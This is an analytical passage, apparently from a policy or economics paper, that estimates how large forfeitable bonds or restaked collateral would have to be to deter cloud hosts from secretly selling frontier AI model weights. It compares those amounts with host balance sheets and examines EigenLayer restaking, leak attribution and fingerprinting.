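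If the chance is one in four, bonds of just over $1 billion are enough to deter a state that wants a three-month lead for its industry. Bonds of $2.5 billion are enough if the state wants a cyber lead worth $1.6 billion, the middle estimate. Bonds of $10 billion are not enough if the cyber lead is worth $13 billion, the upper limit, which values it at the leader's rate of spending. If the chance is one in twenty, bonds of $10 billion are not quite enough for the middle estimate.

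The lower probability may well be more realistic when the buyer is a state. A reseller has to show the model to customers, but an intelligence agency can run it on closed networks where no outsider sees its output. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about never became public. This evidence is indirect, because those attacks were mostly break-ins and a sale involves more people who might talk, but it is still a reason not to assume that investigators would trace one sale in four.

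Distrust between the hosts and the state helps the owner. A host cannot sue a foreign government for failing to refund its bond, so it may demand the money in advance. If the three hosts demand the full $240 million before handing anything over, the minimum price is four times as high. Large payments also leave traces. An owner could require hosts to disclose any substantial income from governments and state-owned companies while the bond is locked, so a host that accepted the refund would risk exposure.

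A larger bond may also only change how a state steals the weights. If a state expects hacking to cost $100 million, bonds of about $133 million per host, at p = 1/4, make hacking cheaper than bribery. Raising the bonds further does nothing to deter that state, because it will get the weights without the hosts' help.

### What a state cannot repay

A foreign government can't easily compensate a manager who goes to prison for selling it weights. Under the US Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government carries a sentence of up to 15 years. The buyer can offer more money or a new life abroad, but many executives would refuse at any price, and a coalition of three companies needs several people to accept. A criminal court demands stronger proof than a bond contract probably would, so conviction is less likely than losing the bond. However, the punishment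 falls on the people who make the decision rather than on the company's shareholders.

Exclusion from markets can cost a host more than a state could refund quietly. Suppose governments and customers stopped buying from any host that had sold weights, and each of the three hosts lost $20 billion in future profits. At p = 1/4, the expected loss would rise by $15 billion, which is more than the highest ceiling for a cyber lead. The state could in principle cover that too, but a company that stayed profitable after losing its customers would attract attention. A host could also lose its supply of advanced chips if the countries that control them cut it off, and the state's money could not replace them if nobody were allowed to sell them.

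These penalties deter only the companies and people they can reach. A large cloud company with American managers and customers in dozens of countries has far more to lose than any bond it would agree to post. A small host with one line of business has little to lose beyond the bond, and the threat of prison is weak too if its managers can move to the buyer's country. A host already based there may be acting on its government's orders, in which case the main remaining threat is the loss of access to foreign markets.

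## The bonds implied, compared with host balance sheets

The estimates of V, the gain from selling a new frontier model to one buyer, are $400 million, $2.5 billion and $10 billion, based on the cost of making an equivalent model. Each estimate implies a bond size, and the bond is useful only if companies that host models can post it.

### Bonds from $133 million to $200 billion

A host that holds the whole model has to post a bond of V / p. If five hosts share the model so that any three can rebuild it, each has to post V / (3p), provided that all three colluders lose their bonds when a theft is traced. Amounts below are in billions of dollars.

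| V | Chance of tracing the leak (p) | One host with the whole model | Each of five hosts, any three of which can rebuild it | Total locked by the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 1/4 | 1.6 | 0.53 | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | 1/20 | 8 | 2.7 | 13.3 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 4.2 |
| 2.5 | 1/4 | 10 | 3.3 | 16.7 |
| 2.5 | 1/20 | 50 | 16.7 | 83.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 40 | 13.3 | 66.7 |
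| 10 | 1/20 | 200 | 66.7 | 333 |

V affects the bond most, because its high value is 25 times its low one. The chance of tracing the leak, p, matters almost as much, with a 20-fold range. Sharing changes the bond per host only threefold. The largest bond in the table is 1,500 times the smallest, so an owner who has not estimated V and p with some care cannot tell how large a bond to ask for.

An owner has little control over what buyers will pay, but it can spend money on tracing. When V is $2.5 billion, raising the chance of tracing a theft from one in twenty to one in four cuts the total that five hosts must lock up from $83.3 billion to $16.7 billion. The $16.7 billion figure assumes that tracing identifies all three colluders. If it identifies only one, the five hosts must post $10 billion each, or $50 billion in total.

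A covert sale to a company is closest to the row with a V of $400 million and a one-in-four chance of being traced, which requires a bond of about $530 million per host. A state may pay $750 million for a three-month lead or $1.6 billion for a lead in hacking, and investigators are less likely to trace a sale to a state. If the chance of tracing it is one in twenty, these prices require bonds of $5 billion and $10.7 billion per host.

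### What the hosts can post

A host can fund a bond from cash it already holds, new borrowing, or free cash flow, which is the cash its operations bring in minus what it spends on buildings and equipment.

Microsoft could post most of these bonds without borrowing. Microsoft (2026) reported $76.8 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of June, against $40.3 billion of debt. Over the year, its operations brought in $182.9 billion and it spent $115.9 billion on property and equipment, which left $67.0 billion. It returned $48.7 billion of that to shareholders through dividends and share repurchases, leaving $18.3 billion.

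Microsoft's equity, its assets minus everything it owes, was $442.4 billion, but this is a poor guide to how much it could post as a bond. Its assets include $313.1 billion of property and equipment, which it needs to run its business, and $119.7 billion of goodwill. It can't put goodwill in escrow, because goodwill is an accounting entry for the amount it paid for other businesses above the value of their identifiable assets.

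Even Microsoft may have less cash to spare next year. 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) puts its capital spending at $45.2 billion in the September quarter and its full-year forecast at $175 billion. If its operations brought in only as much cash as last year, about $8 billion would remain. That is probably too pessimistic, because the forecast includes leases that require less cash upfront, and Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* shows operating income rising by 21 per cent.

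Amazon's free cash flow is negative. Its operations brought in $168.3 billion in the year to September, but it spent $42.4 billion more than that on property and equipment (Amazon, 2026). A year earlier it had $14.8 billion left over. It plans to invest about $220 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). Alphabet also burned through more cash in the third quarter, when it bought more than $51 billion of property and equipment, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

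In June, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Amazon's and Alphabet's results fit that forecast, but Microsoft's do not. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening financial divide, with soaring costs pushing some of Microsoft's rivals towards the capital markets. Tully describes capital spending at SpaceX, one of Anthropic's suppliers of computing power, as "mushrooming". So for most large hosts, a bond would compete with new data centres for borrowed money.

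Specialists that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, have much less room. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, gives CoreWeave's results for the third quarter of 2026:

| CoreWeave, third quarter of 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66 billion |
| Operating income | $207 million |
| Interest | $846 million |
| Net loss | $709 million |
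| Debt at the end of September | $46.9 billion |
| Contracted future revenue | $132.5 billion |
| Planned capital spending, full year | $37 billion to $39 billion |

Operating income covered only a quarter of the interest. During those three months CoreWeave raised about $4.2 billion by selling notes convertible into shares, and closed a $2.6 billion loan. It also expected about $9 billion of customer prepayments and deposits over the following three months. Its finance chief told analysts that, at current yields, it did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at parent-company level through 2027. Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, reports that the shares had by then lost more than 40 per cent of their value in a month.

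A $530 million bond would take more than two and a half quarters of CoreWeave's operating income before interest, and a $3.3 billion bond would take four years of that income.

The next table covers every per-host bond in the first table. Amazon and Alphabet would have to borrow, draw on existing cash or build less to post a bond. For these two companies, the table compares each bond with their capital spending.

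| Bond per host | Microsoft, from free cash flow | Amazon and Alphabet | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $0.83 billion | Yes | Not from free cash flow; up to two days of capital spending | Only from loans, new shares or prepayments |
| $1.6 billion to $3.3 billion | Yes | Not from free cash flow; up to six days | Only from the same sources; up to 37% of the expected prepayments |
| $8 billion to $16.7 billion | Yes, on last year's figures | Not from free cash flow; up to a month | No |
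| $40 billion to $66.7 billion | Only by paying shareholders nothing for a year | Not from free cash flow; up to four months | No |
| $200 billion | No | No; about a year | No |

Amazon and Alphabet lack free cash flow, but they could post a bond of $16.7 billion by delaying a month's construction. But a bond of that size exceeds CoreWeave's expected revenue for the whole year.

An owner who wants five independent hosts may have to include some financially weaker ones, which makes the scheme more expensive. Suppose three giants and two specialists share a model, V is $2.5 billion and the chance of tracing is one in four. Any three hosts must have $10 billion at stake between them. If each specialist can post only $500 million, each giant has to post $9 billion, because the two specialists need only one giant to complete a coalition. The total rises from $16.7 billion with equal bonds to $28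 billion. If the owner adds a third specialist, the scheme fails, since the three specialists can collude with only $1.5 billion at stake.

### When the penalty exceeds the assets

The economist Steven Shavell explained the main difficulty with replacing the bond with a $10 billion contractual penalty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it treats any larger liability as if it equalled its assets. It therefore takes too little care to avoid harm. It also has less reason to buy liability insurance, which would partly cover losses the company would never have to pay.

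A host with $2 billion of assets and no debt can lose at most $2 billion, even if its contract sets a $10 billion penalty. If the chance of tracing the theft is one in four, the host's expected loss is $500 million rather than the $2.5 billion implied by the contract. The penalty therefore does not deter the host if it can earn $833 million as its third of a $2.5 billion sale.

A bond solves part of this problem, because the host has already locked up the money. But the bond can't be larger than what the host can raise, so the host in the example would still have at most $2 billion to lose.

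Debt lowers that limit further, because lenders may already have a claim on the same assets. Fortune (2026) reports that CoreWeave had $46.7 billion of property and equipment at mid-year, mostly AI chips. Its debt at the end of September was about as large. Suppose a host offers as its bond $5 billion of chips that already secure a $4 billion loan. After a leak, the lender takes the first $4 billion and the model's owner receives $1 billion. The host also loses only $1 billion, because giving up the chips pays off its loan.

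Chips are risky collateral even when no lender has a claim on them, because they can lose value quickly. Fortune reports that some investors fear newer chips could do this to CoreWeave's. If the chips in the example lost 20 per cent of their value, the bond would be worth nothing. The problem is spreading to larger companies. Short-lived equipment such as chips now accounts for about 75 per cent of Microsoft's capital spending, 财联社 reports; a year earlier, the share was half. An owner should therefore insist on cash or government securities that the host has not pledged to anyone else.

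A host can pledge its future income as well as its equipment. CoreWeave is planning a loan tied to customer contracts, which would probably give the lenders first claim on those customers' payments, so a model's owner could not count on seizing them.

Financial distress also makes a cash bond a weaker deterrent. Suppose a host has a one-in-three chance of going bankrupt for reasons unrelated to any leak. If it did, its lenders would get the bond money back and its shareholders would get nothing. Forfeiting a $3 billion bond therefore costs the shareholders only $2 billion on average, and the owner would have to ask for 50 per cent more to deter them equally. A host in distress would also be the most tempted by the proceeds of a theft. One third of a $2.5 billion sale would roughly cover CoreWeave's interest bill for one quarter. Nothing suggests that CoreWeave would consider such a sale,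 but an owner has to set bonds for hosts whose honesty it cannot observe.

### One host, several developers

Large hosts serve competing models. Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to models from many developers, and Amazon says it added new closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI in the third quarter. If Amazon held complete copies of three developers' weights, and each developer required the $10 billion bond for the middle value at a one-in-four chance, Amazon would have to lock up $30 billion.

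The host would naturally prefer to post one $10 billion bond for all three. That is enough if it steals one model, but a dishonest host could copy everything at once. How large the shared bond has to be depends on the buyers and on the investigators:

- Three separate buyers might pay $7.5 billion in total. If all three leaks come to light together or not at all, the bond has to be $30 billion, and sharing saves nothing.
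- A single buyer has less use for a second frontier model. If each extra model adds only a quarter of the first one's value, the total is $3.75 billion and the bond $15 billion.
- Three developers may investigate independently. If each has a one-in-four chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (3/4)^3, or 58 per cent. A $13 billion bond is then enough to deter the $7.5 billion theft, provided that one proven leak costs the host the entire bond.

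Sharing a bond can therefore save a good deal of capital, but the first developer to prove a leak would take the whole bond, which gives each developer a reason to accuse the host early. Their contracts would have to specify in advance how to divide a forfeited bond.

Separate bonds avoid the conflict only if different money backs each one. A developer that sees only its own contract cannot tell whether the host has promised the same $10 billion to two competitors. A common administrator could check this, but the developers would have to trust it with the details of their hosting arrangements.

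### Future business as a bond

Large hosts might not need a bond, because they already have a great deal to lose. In Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler's model of this idea, *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), customers cannot check quality before they buy. A seller can therefore profit once by cheating, but customers who discover the fraud stop buying. The seller stays honest if the profits it would lose are worth more than the gain from cheating, which requires a price above the lowest cost of supplying good quality.

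If a seller earns $100 million a year more from its customers than it could earn elsewhere, and discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, that extra income is worth $1 billion. The seller would not cheat for a gain smaller than that, even without a bond or a court.

Anthropic's hosting contracts show how large such an implicit bond might be. According to Tully, its prospectus lists seven infrastructure agreements, together worth $630 billion, with partners including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. About 70 per cent of that sum, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity.

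The profit hosts make on these agreements is not public, but their overall profit margins give a rough idea. Amazon's cloud division earned $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter, a margin of 39 per cent. CoreWeave's operating margin was 5.7 per cent.

| | Revenue | Profit at the margin of Amazon's cloud division | Profit at CoreWeave's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven agreements | $630 billion | $244 billion | $36 billion |
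| The non-cancellable part | $441 billion | $171 billion | $25 billion |
| An average agreement | $90 billion | $35 billion | $5 billion |

The figures in the middle column are generous, because some of the agreements are equipment leases, which may earn the supplier less than cloud services, and because the money arrives over several years. Profit of $35 billion spread evenly over five years would be worth about $26 billion today at a 10 per cent discount rate.

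Even so, $26 billion is well above the $16.7 billion bond that each of five hosts would have to post at the middle value and a one-in-twenty chance. If a traced leak cost a large host that much, an owner would not need to ask it for a bond.

CoreWeave's implicit bond is far smaller. Its $132.5 billion of contracted revenue would produce $7.5 billion of operating income at its current margin, and its interest bill is about four times its operating income. Its shareholders are counting on better margins. Until margins improve, the hosts with the least to lose from a ruined reputation would also struggle most to post a bond.

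### Whether the business would really be lost

Klein and Leffler's argument depends on investments that lose their value when customers leave, such as a brand name, but a host that loses a customer can rent the same AI chips to someone else. D'Innocenzio reports that Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as the company installed it.

Assume that an average $90 billion agreement runs for five years, so the host receives $18 billion a year. If Anthropic leaves and the machines stand idle for three months, the host loses $4.5 billion of revenue. Nearly all of that is lost profit, because the host has already paid for the buildings and chips. If a new customer then pays the same price, the host loses nothing more, and the implicit bond is $4.5 billion, about an eighth of the $35 billion in the table.

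In a glut, the host could lose more than its expected profit, because it would still have to pay for chips that earned nothing. If the owner left early, the host could lose most of the $90 billion. The threat of lost business is therefore weakest in a shortage, when an owner also has the most trouble finding other hosts.

Anthropic might be unable to leave a host. A customer can normally end even a non-cancellable contract over a sufficiently serious breach, but may have to prove the breach in court, which is as hard as proving it to whoever administers a bond. On suspicion alone, Anthropic could drop only the cancellable 30 per cent.

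This distinction makes a large difference when leaks are hard to prove. Take a host with an average agreement, and suppose that the chance of proof is one in twenty and the chance of strong suspicion one in four:

- The non-cancellable part accounts for $3.15 billion of the $4.5 billion loss. At one in twenty, the expected loss is about $160 million.
- The cancellable part accounts for $1.35 billion. At one in four, the expected loss is about $340 million.
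- Together they come to about $500 million, while the host's third of a $2.5 billion sale is $833 million. A bond has to make up the difference of about $340 million, so it has to be $6.8 billion.

If the host had no future business at stake, the bond would have to be $16.7 billion. If the host could find no other customer and lost the full $35 billion of profit, its expected loss from stealing the weights would be $3.8 billion, and no bond would be needed. The case for a bond from a large host therefore depends mainly on how easily it can rent its machines to someone else.

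An owner may also prefer to stay with a host it suspects. Leaving would not recover the weights, and replacing the host's capacity could be expensive, since Anthropic was already paying high prices for short-term capacity in the third quarter. If it left Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic would also lose sales through that company's marketplace. It could instead keep its newest models off the host's machines and use those machines for less sensitive work. A host that expects this response has less to lose from a leak.

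A host could lose more from other customers' reactions than from the loss of one developer. Amazon's cloud division has $578 billion of unfulfilled orders, according to 鲍, and Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted commercial business. If Amazon's cloud division lost a tenth of its orders, it would lose about $22 billion of profit at its current margin. Some of those orders come from AI developers with an obvious reason to leave, though a retailer that rents computers to run its website has much less reason.

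Past security failures suggest that customers rarely leave in large numbers. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, and a government review board later concluded that the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft's revenue nevertheless rose from $245 billion in the year to June 2024 to $332 billion two years later. However, customers may forgive a company that failed to stop a foreign intelligence service more readily than one that sold a client's property.

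Hosts that own shares in the developer would also lose money on them. Amazon recorded gains of $9.5 billion on its investments in Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025, so its stake was probably worth at least that much. If news of a leak cut the value of a $9.5 billion stake by 5 per cent, Amazon would lose $475 million, more than half of its share of a $2.5 billion sale. But a state that bought the weights would try to keep the leak secret, which could prevent this loss.

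Lin and colleagues advise designers to use an upper limit for what a leak is worth and a lower limit for what the leakers would lose. An owner following that advice would subtract about $4.5 billion from the bond for the future business a large host with an average agreement has at stake, and almost nothing for a specialist with CoreWeave's margins.

An owner could give a weaker host more to lose by paying it more than the going rate, as Klein and Leffler's theory implies. When V is $2.5 billion and the chance of tracing a theft is one in four, each of five hosts needs $3.3 billion at stake. A premium of 3.7 per cent over a $90 billion agreement would put that much at stake without a bond. But the unpaid premium shrinks with every payment, and by the start of the fifth year only about $670 million would remain, a fifth of what is needed. The host might then be receiving a model as valuable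 as the one it held in the first year.

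## Restaking pools as a source of collateral

A host that can't raise a bond itself could post other people's money, as a defendant does with a bail bondsman. Restaking is a newer version of this on blockchains. People take cryptocurrency that already secures one network and also pledge it as collateral for other services. They agree in advance that they may lose money if a company they back breaks its promise.

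### From deposit to penalty

Ethereum pays people who lock up ether, its currency, and help to confirm transactions. It takes some of this stake if they cheat. EigenLayer, the largest restaking protocol, lets them pledge the same stake again. It is now part of a platform called EigenCloud, and the company behind both is Eigen Labs. EigenLayer's white paper and EigenCloud's current rules describe the process:

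1. A depositor gives EigenLayer's contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, control over staked ether or over tokens that represent it.
2. The depositor delegates this stake to an operator, a company that runs software for outside services.
3. The operator signs up with a service and allocates part of the delegated stake to it. The service sets the conditions under which it may take that part.
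4. The service pays for the security. The operator keeps a fraction and passes the rest to its depositors.
5. If the service decides that the operator broke a condition, it can slash up to the whole allocation. The depositors who chose that operator lose their money. After seven days, anyone can trigger the final step, which destroys the money or pays it to a recipient the service named in advance.

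To protect weights, a model's owner would set up the service and each host would become an operator. The host could then back its promise with billions of dollars without using its own cash.

The owner could not always collect the money, because EigenCloud's rules exclude directly staked ether from payouts and lock it forever once it is slashed. This does not affect deterrence, and it prevents the owner from profiting directly from a false accusation. However, the pool could compensate the owner only if depositors used other tokens.

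### The rule for sizing the stake

EigenLayer's white paper compares the cost of corruption, which is the stake that attackers would lose, with the profit from corruption. All services are secure if, for every group of stakers,

the group's total stake > the total profit from every service the group can corrupt.

Checking every group is slow, so the white paper also gives a condition that each staker can check alone. It is enough that

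the staker's stake > the sum, over its services, of g × V / α,

where g is the staker's share of the stake behind a service, V is the profit from corrupting that service, and α is the fraction of its stake needed to corrupt it. For five equal hosts, any three of which can rebuild a model worth $2.5 billion to a buyer, g is 1/5 and α is 3/5. Each host needs 1/5 × $2.5 billion ÷ 3/5, or $833 million. This matches the earlier rule for a certain penalty, V / k. If the same stake also backs a second such model, the requirement doubles to $1.67 billion.

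The white paper's rule leaves out the chance that an attacker escapes, which is reasonable when a program can prove the offence from public records. But if investigators would trace only one leak in four, each host would need $3.3 billion in collateral.

### How much the pools hold

EigenCloud held about $4.15 billion in deposits on 2 December 2026, according to DefiLlama, a website that tracks deposits in blockchain protocols. This is 81 per cent below its peak of $22.06 billion on 14 August 2025. The 14 restaking protocols that DefiLlama follows held a total of $4.7 billion. The next table compares EigenCloud's deposits with the total that five hosts would have to lock up.

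| Gain from theft and chance of tracing it | Total for five hosts | Compared with EigenCloud in December 2026 | Compared with its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million, 1/4 | $2.7 billion | 0.64 times | 0.12 times |
| $2.5 billion, certain | $4.2 billion | 1.0 times | 0.19 times |
| $2.5 billion, 1/4 | $16.7 billion | 4.0 times | 0.76 times |
| $2.5 billion, 1/20 | $83.3 billion | 20 times | 3.8 times |

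One host's bond of $3.3 billion would use four fifths of the assets in EigenCloud. Estimates of the whole restaking market differ. CoinLab's *Restaking and slashing risks explained* (2026) puts it at $6.81 billion on 25 November, but even that is only about 41% of the $16.7 billion.

The pool shrank partly because its biggest customer, ether.fi, left. ether.fi issues a token that represents staked ether, and until this year that token included restaking. The Defiant's *ether.fi Removes Restaking From weETH, Nearing A Full EigenLayer Exit* (2026) reports that about half of ether.fi's assets were in EigenLayer in early 2026 and less than 1 per cent by August. Restaking deposits had already been falling since protocols began giving out fewer free tokens, so they seem to depend on rewards. An owner willing to pay enough might attract them back, and at its peak EigenCloud could have covered the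 $16.7 billion with a quarter to spare.

Depositors now earn almost nothing. DefiLlama counted $171,086 of fees in 30 days, or about $2.1 million a year, which is 0.05 per cent of the pool. At that rate, a one-in-2,000 chance each year of losing the whole deposit would cancel out the return. In January 2025, fees were $19 million on $14 billion of deposits, equivalent to 1.6 per cent a year. DefiLlama also lists $164,304 of token incentives for the latest 30 days, nearly as much as the fees, so services may be paying almost nothing.

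EigenLayer's white paper uses a return of 5 per cent a year to illustrate what stakers expect from a new service. If depositors wanted the same for backing a host, they would need $167 million a year on $3.3 billion, about 80 times what the entire pool earns now. The white paper argues that restakers should accept much less because their ether already earns Ethereum's rewards. In theory, they need nothing extra if an honest operator can never lose its stake.

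That argument is weak for model hosts, because depositors cannot see into a data centre and a judge may make mistakes. If depositors think there is a 1 per cent chance each year of losing the whole $3.3 billion, they need $33 million a year to break even. This is still 16 times the pool's current income, and it does not include payment for the operator or compensation to depositors for taking the risk.

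### One stake behind several promises

The main attraction of restaking is that the same money can protect several services. Suppose a blockchain has $10 billion of stake and three smaller services have $1 billion each. An attacker can compromise an application that depends on all four by corrupting the $1 billion staked in any one of the smaller services. EigenLayer's white paper argues that if everyone pools their stake, the attacker has to corrupt $13 billion.

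The same white paper shows how reusing stake can make theft profitable. In its example, a service holds $2 million of other people's money and is backed by $8 million of stake. Anyone who controls half of that stake can take the money, but they would lose at least $4 million to gain $2 million. If the same stake backs ten such services, the stakers can take $20 million and lose at most $8 million.

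Shared stake can also fail in a chain. A software error might destroy enough stake to make one service worth attacking. The attackers lose their own stake in the process, which leaves other services with less protection. Naveen Durvasula and Tim Roughgarden proved a limit on the damage. If every attack costs at least a fraction γ more than it earns, a sudden loss of a share ψ of all stake cannot lead to a total loss of more than

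(1 + 1/γ) × ψ.

If attacks cost 10 per cent more than they earn, a loss of 0.1 per cent of the stake can grow to at most 1.1 per cent, and a loss of 5 per cent to at most 55 per cent. If attacks cost twice what they earn, a 5 per cent loss can grow to at most 10 per cent. The bonds in the table above include no such margin, so an owner relying on shared stake would have to ask for a larger bond.

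Weak points are hard to find in a large network. *Elastic Restaking Networks* (2025), a study of stake that can stretch to cover several services, proves that searching for profitable attacks is NP-complete in general, so no known method stays fast as the network grows. Five hosts with one model can form only 16 coalitions large enough to steal it, and an owner could check these by hand. But CoinLab reports that EigenLayer had more than 2,000 operators when slashing began in April 2025. *Elastic Restaking Networks* also finds that sharing stake helps in some cases, where one combined network is more robust than two separate networks with the same total stake.

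EigenLayer originally let any service slash an operator's entire stake. Under the newer rules in EigenCloud's *Unique Stake*, an operator divides its stake among services, and each service can slash only its own part. In one example, an operator with 100 ether allocates 85 to several services and leaves 15 that none of them can slash, though Ethereum itself can still penalise ether staked directly with it.

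This would let each developer check on the blockchain that a host had not promised the same money to a competitor, a check that private contracts don't provide. But each dollar can back only one developer's bond, so three developers who each want $3.3 billion from the same host would need about $10 billion in total, more than twice what EigenCloud holds.

### When the price of ether falls

The dollar value of most restaked collateral depends on the price of ether, while a thief is paid in dollars. The Defiant reported an ether price of $1,906 in August 2026, and CoinLab showed $1,639 in late November. A $3.3 billion bond posted in ether in August would have fallen to $2.9 billion by late November, while the weights might have lost little of their value to a buyer.

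An owner could demand extra stake as a reserve against price falls. To have $3.3 billion left after a 30 per cent fall, the owner would need $4.8 billion at the start, slightly more than DefiLlama's total for all restaking protocols. The owner could also require the host to add stake whenever the price drops, but these demands would come when depositors were already nervous. EigenCloud's deposits fell by 28 per cent between 3 November and 2 December because of some mixture of lower prices and withdrawals.

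Services can choose which tokens they accept, so an owner could accept only tokens pegged to the dollar. This would remove most of the price risk, but it would exclude the staked ether that makes restaking pools large. EIGEN, the platform's own token, would be the worst choice. It lost 40 per cent of its value in the 30 days to early December and was 98 per cent below its 2024 high.

### Who loses the money

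The most serious problem with a pool is that the host decides whether to steal, but its depositors pay most of the penalty. EigenLayer's security rule treats stakers as the potential attackers, but with delegation, the operator controls the machines and may own very little of the stake.

If the host with a $3.3 billion bond puts up 5 per cent of it, or $167 million, depositors supply the other $3.2 billion. If the host then joins two others in selling the weights for $2.5 billion, its share is $833 million. With a one-in-four chance of being traced, it expects to lose $42 million of its own money. To deter the sale, the host's own stake would have to be 20 times larger, which is the full bond.

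EigenLayer's white paper advises depositors to choose operators with a good record. That gives hosts a reason to protect their reputation, but it would steer money towards Amazon and Microsoft rather than the specialist hosts that need it most.

A contract could make the host repay the depositors after a slashing, much as a defendant may have to repay a bail bondsman. The host would then have its own assets at stake again. Amazon, for example, could borrow collateral this way instead of delaying construction. But depositors would need a legal claim against the host, which a blockchain deposit alone does not give them. The claim would also be worth little if the host had few unpledged assets.

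Open pools also make it easier for a buyer to reimburse the host for the bond. A state that wanted the weights could deposit the stake itself, through accounts that hide its identity, and delegate it to the host. If the service later took the stake, the state would bear the loss and the host would owe nothing. This amounts to paying the refund described earlier in advance. An owner who saw only that the bond was fully funded might never suspect the arrangement.

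### Who decides that a host leaked

A program on a blockchain can tell whether an operator signed two conflicting blocks, because both signatures are in front of it. It can't tell whether someone copied a file in a data centre. In its paper on the EIGEN token, Eigen Labs sorts offences by who can recognise them:

- A program can prove some offences from records on the blockchain, such as the two conflicting signatures.
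- Reasonable observers can agree on others, which Eigen Labs calls intersubjective. If an operator that supplies prices reports that one bitcoin is worth one dollar, anyone can see that it is wrong.
- Only the victim can recognise the rest. The example Eigen Labs gives is a group of companies that each hold a share of a secret and collude to reveal it. The secret's owner knows that it leaked, but outsiders can't tell whether the holders or the owner leaked it.

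This last example is almost exactly a coalition of hosts. Eigen Labs concludes that nobody can attribute or punish such an offence, and that the only protection is to choose many independent holders. That is too pessimistic if investigators find a record of the payment, because outsiders could then agree on who was guilty. Still, the conclusion is notable because Eigen Labs's business is selling slashable collateral.

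Eigen Labs proposes to punish offences that people can judge by splitting the EIGEN token. Operators lock up EIGEN as their stake. Anyone who believes that some of them cheated can create a new version of the token in which the accused own nothing. Honest holders can exchange their old tokens for new ones, and everyone then decides which version to use. If they choose the new one, the accused's old tokens become worthless. The challenger has to destroy some of its own tokens to create the new version and loses them if people keep the old one, which discourages frivolous accusations.

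Suppose there are 1,000 tokens and the accused hold 200. If everyone moves to the new version of the token and the total value stays the same, each of the remaining 800 tokens gains 25 per cent, ignoring the challenger's share. Eigen Labs would require every challenge to remove a minimum fraction of all tokens, so that this gain compensates people for investigating and switching. It might therefore be impossible to challenge a single host with a small stake.

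The method relies on people seeing the same evidence. Eigen Labs warns of "intersubjective collapse", in which honest observers disagree and the new token never replaces the old one. Disputes over weights would be prone to this. The owner might have only confidential access logs, or a tip from an intelligence agency that will not let it publish the source. Few token holders could judge whether two models had the same weights, even if allowed to inspect them.

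The token is also worth far too little. DefiLlama values all EIGEN in circulation at about $113 million and the staked EIGEN at $30.5 million, less than 1 per cent of one $3.3 billion bond. CoinDesk's *The Protocol* (2024) reported that the splitting mechanism was unfinished when Eigen Labs announced the token.

EigenCloud's current rules offer a simpler route, because a service may slash an operator for any reason without proving anything on the blockchain. In the early design, a committee of well-known people from the Ethereum and EigenLayer communities could veto a penalty, but EigenCloud no longer has a committee shared across services. A model's owner could therefore write a contract allowing it to slash a host at will, but no sensible host or depositor would accept that. The two sides could instead give that power to a panel of arbitrators. Eigen Labs objects to such committees because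 a corrupt one can punish honest operators, and a panel that controls $3.3 billion would be worth bribing. Even so, a panel is probably the best option for leaks, since arbitrators can examine secret evidence and hear the host's defence. The blockchain would then do little more than hold the money, which a bank could also do.

### Deposits that AI networks already use

Some projects have combined AI models with forfeitable deposits, though the offences they target are easier to prevent than a secret sale of weights. *OML* (2024) proposes a way to give hosts a copy of a model and still charge for each use. Before handing over the copy, the owner trains it to give secret responses to secret questions. These pairs of questions and responses are known as fingerprints. The host signs a licence, posts collateral and promises to report every query to a platform, which records permission for each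 one.

Independent checkers then pose as customers and ask the secret questions. If the host's service gives the secret response and the platform has no matching permission, the host loses collateral. *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) describes giving each host its own marked copy, so that the response also identifies which copy produced it.

Frequent checks can make this penalty fairly certain. If a host hides one query in ten and checkers send 20 questions at random, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent. The host also gains little from each hidden query, so a modest deposit could be enough.

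Fingerprinting fails against a buyer who keeps the model private, because checkers can't query it. If the stolen copy does appear in public, the fingerprints can show which host received it. They are less useful when hosts hold shares of one model, because every coalition rebuilds the same marked copy. The owner also knows the secret questions, so it could falsely accuse a host.

Bittensor, a blockchain network, has a working deposit system. The network is divided into markets called subnets, where companies and individuals known as miners supply computing power, predictions or other AI services, and validators score their work. A July 2026 upgrade let each subnet turn part of a miner's registration fee into collateral, according to Bittensor's *The V437 Upgrade* (2026). The feature is off by default.

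Bittensor's *Registration collateral* gives an example in which a miner pays 10 TAO, the network's currency, to register. The network keeps 2 and locks 8 as a deposit, which the miner gets back gradually as it earns rewards. In another example, a market for rented AI chips requires 25 of the subnet's own tokens per machine. These are entry fees, probably worth a few thousand dollars at most, and they don't help estimate the price of a frontier model.

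A miner loses its deposit when validators stop scoring it, for instance because the miner withdrew a machine a customer had rented. The miner then earns no rewards, so the deposit stays frozen. This requires no finding of guilt on the blockchain, and validators can reverse it by scoring the miner again. Nobody receives the frozen money, so validators have little reason to punish an honest miner.

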